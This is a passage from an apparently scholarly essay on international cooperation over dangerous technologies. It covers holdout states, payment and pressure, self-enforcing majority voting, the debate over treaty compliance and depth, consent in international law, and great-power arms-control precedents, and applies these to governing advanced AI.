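Some states may also want the technology for its own sake. A state that values it at 8 would rather have it than join and get 6.5, even if it believes every promise the others make. The others could change its mind by paying it slightly more than 1.5. Divided among nine states, this is less than 0.2 each, much less than the 6.5 each of them stands to gain. The ozone fund worked roughly like this for China and India.

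However, the holdout can ask for much more than 1.5, because the other nine states together gain 58.5 from the treaty. Other states may then claim that they want the technology just as badly, and nobody can verify what a government actually wants.

The other nine states can also apply pressure. If each can impose the penalty of 0.5, refusal is worth only 3.5 to the holdout, so it joins. South Korea faced similar pressure and gave up a plutonium plant when the United States threatened their alliance. But if the holdout is so large that each penalty takes away only 0.1, refusal is still worth 7.1, and it stays out.

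Members of a pollution treaty can start without the holdouts and make them want to join. But when a single state can use a technology to undo everyone else's restraint, starting without that state achieves little unless doing so leads it to join later. Whether it joins depends mostly on how much more it would gain from the technology than from the treaty, and on whether payment or pressure can make up the difference.

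### Majority voting without an enforcer

Joining is only part of the problem, because a member that loses a vote can ignore the result. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2006) argue that a state will obey a majority decision that no one can enforce if it expects to gain more from future cooperation than from defying that decision.

*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, the earlier working paper (Maggi and Morelli, 2003), has a simple example. Two states consider a joint action that works only if both take part. A state that favours the action has a net gain of 0.5 from it, and a state that opposes it has a net loss of 0.2. If one is in favour and the other against, acting therefore produces a combined gain of 0.3. If neither knows in advance which side it will be on, both should prefer a rule under which one vote is enough to a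 rule that requires two.

If each state is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, the one-vote rule is worth an average of 0.2 per decision to each state, compared with 0.125 under unanimity. A state that is outvoted today can avoid a loss of 0.2 by refusing to act. If refusal ends the cooperation, the state loses an average of 0.2 on every later decision. It will therefore comply as long as it gives each decision at least half the weight of the one before. If the opponent's cost rises from 1.2 to 1.4, that weight has to be at least 0.73. Below that level, only unanimity survives, because it never requires a state to act against its interests.

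The model predicts that majority voting will be more common where governments care about the future, where an organisation takes decisions often, and where members usually want similar things. Payments to the losing side also make majority voting more likely. An organisation may use majority voting for minor questions and unanimity for important ones, as the EU does. The model also predicts that organisations will move from unanimity to majority voting as they grow, but not back.

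Daniel Blake and Autumn Lockwood Payton, in *Balancing Design Objectives* (2015), coded the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations and found majority rules more often than unanimity or weighted votes. Most UN agencies use some form of majority rule, while NATO requires unanimity. But counting rules overstates how often majorities impose decisions on the minority. The ozone treaty would count as having majority rule, yet its members have never put a change in its limits to a vote.

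The model assumes that states choose the rule without knowing which side they will be on. This is reasonable for a body that will settle hundreds of questions about fish or postage, but it is the model's weakest assumption for a dangerous technology. If only two countries lead in a technology, both know that proposals to restrict it will be aimed at them. Maggi and Morelli suggest in the working paper, without fully working out the case, that when some members have less to lose from a breakdown, the best rule that can survive may give only those members a veto. This closely matches the Security Council, and it means that removing a veto could make an organisation's decisions easier to pass but less likely to be obeyed.

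### What compliance figures leave out

In the 1990s, lawyers and political scientists debated whether treaties need enforcement. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that states usually keep their treaties, and that violations result more often from unclear wording or a lack of means than from a decision to cheat. They recommended reporting, advice and help instead of sanctions, which they considered rarely available, rarely used and unlikely to work.

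Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but argued that governments may prefer to write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. A country whose factories are already closing, for example, can keep a promise to cut emissions by 2 per cent without changing its policies. Downs and colleagues therefore measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. They expected deeper treaties to need stronger enforcement because states gain more by breaking them. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, later reported a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements.

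Defenders of the managerial view can reply that this does not show that enforcement causes depth. Governments that are serious about a problem may ask for both. Treaties can also start shallow and deepen, as the ozone treaty did. Low compliance can also understate what a treaty achieves. A state that promises to halve its emissions and cuts them by 30 per cent has broken its promise, but it has done more than a state that promised a 2 per cent cut and delivered it. For this reason, Raustiala (2000) separates compliance from effectiveness in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*.

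Downs and colleagues have the stronger argument about dangerous technologies, because a shallow ban on a weapon is close to useless. Their warning applies to membership as well as compliance. Nearly every state has joined the 1992 climate convention and, as Barrett points out, compliance is perfect, since the convention does not require anyone to cut emissions.

*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest test of what treaties achieve. It pools results from the 82 most rigorous of the 224 studies it found on the effects of treaties. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what they were meant to do, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. In those fields, enforcement was the only feature under the negotiators' control that appeared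 to improve the results.

This fits Barrett's models and Downs's warning, but the evidence has limits. As with the NPT, states that ratify differ from those that do not. Trade is also easy to measure, while a prevented war or bomb leaves no record. Enforcement is most common in trade and finance, where governments have other reasons to cooperate, so there are fewer examples for judging its effect elsewhere. A field's average is a poor guide to a particular treaty, since environmental treaties include the successful ozone protocol. Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties seem to work more through social pressure and shared norms than through slow legal processes, which partly supports the managerial school.

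### The case against requiring consent

If voluntary ratification lets so many treaties fail, states could rely on it less. Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, argued in *Against Consent* (2012) that international law gives consent too much weight, which creates a strong bias towards the status quo. When every affected state has to agree, a change that would greatly help 190 countries can fail because it slightly harms one. In theory the winners could compensate the loser, but bargaining among so many governments is slow, and each has a reason to exaggerate its losses.

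Guzman wanted to keep consent but make more use of methods that do not need it from every state, including standards that international organisations issue without making them formally binding. Governments already accept some exceptions to consent, such as the Security Council's 2004 resolution on weapons of mass destruction.

Defenders of consent think international law needs it. The philosopher and lawyer Matthew Lister, in *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law* (2011), argued that actual consent is a possible and suitable way to justify much of international law, because relations between states differ from relations between citizens. Small countries also have a practical reason to worry about losing consent, since the preferences of the strongest states may replace it. Nico Krisch, in *The Decay of Consent* (2014), found that formal treaty-making had changed less than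 people supposed, but that powerful states increasingly acted through informal groups or alone.

Guzman is right that consent protects the status quo, including a dangerous one. But in the numerical example, little would change if the other nine states declared the holdout bound by the treaty. The holdout would still value the technology at 8 and the treaty at 6.5, so the others would still have to pay or pressure it. Baruch's critics made a similar point about a veto over punishing a great power. Dropping consent helps most with states that are small, indifferent or slow. It could also make pressure easier to organise, because governments are more willing to punish a state for breaking a rule than for declining to sign a treaty.

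### What great powers have given up

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. They test this claim against three treaties that look like exceptions.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons, but germs could harm the side that used them, and nuclear weapons were available and more effective. British analysts thought biological weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union kept making the weapons in secret. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit but allowed states to develop them, and the superpowers had by then largely lost interest in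 putting them there. The 1972 treaty on missile defence limited systems that did not yet work well, and the United States left the treaty once those systems began to look practical.

Other treaties fit the pattern. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their land-based medium-range missiles, but both kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft. The countries that gave up the most chemical weapons also had nuclear weapons.

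The naval treaty of 1922 weakens the claim without refuting it. Battleships were still the main measure of sea power, yet Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building them for ten years, with few exceptions, and to scrap many they had. But the treaty limited the number of battleships rather than banning them. The five states kept large fleets and went on building cruisers and submarines, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934.

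Emery-Xu and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that great powers have not accepted inspection as intrusive as the kind they impose on others. As Wasil and colleagues describe, the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons let each superpower's inspectors stay at certain sites of the other around the clock and check every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. But both countries accepted this while keeping thousands of warheads, so a missed violation would not have left either of them defenceless. A ban on the technology itself would give a successful cheat a much larger advantage.

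The substitute claim warrants caution for two reasons. Few powerful military technologies have faced a serious attempt at a ban, so the absence of an example is weaker evidence than it sounds. "Ready substitute" is also a flexible term, since in hindsight one can nearly always find something that a state used in place of what it gave up.

The claim still helps explain why great powers accept treaties against the spread of weapons more easily than limits on themselves. Such treaties protect their lead and can be verified less intrusively. A tenth nuclear state also alters the balance of power far less than the first did. For advanced AI, Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore regard a non-proliferation treaty as the option with the best precedent, though they doubt it would be enough if the leading states kept taking greater risks.

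New substitutes can also reduce what a holdout gains from refusing. Chemical companies developed replacements partly because they expected governments to restrict CFCs, and an AI treaty might similarly permit weaker or more specialised systems that meet most military and commercial needs. In the example, a permitted substitute worth 2 to the state that values the technology at 8 would raise its return from joining to 8.5, enough for it to join without payment or threats. States also find a weapon easier to renounce when they believe it would hurt them as well as their enemies, as with biological weapons, so a government's view of the danger to itself may matter as much as anything its rivals can offer.
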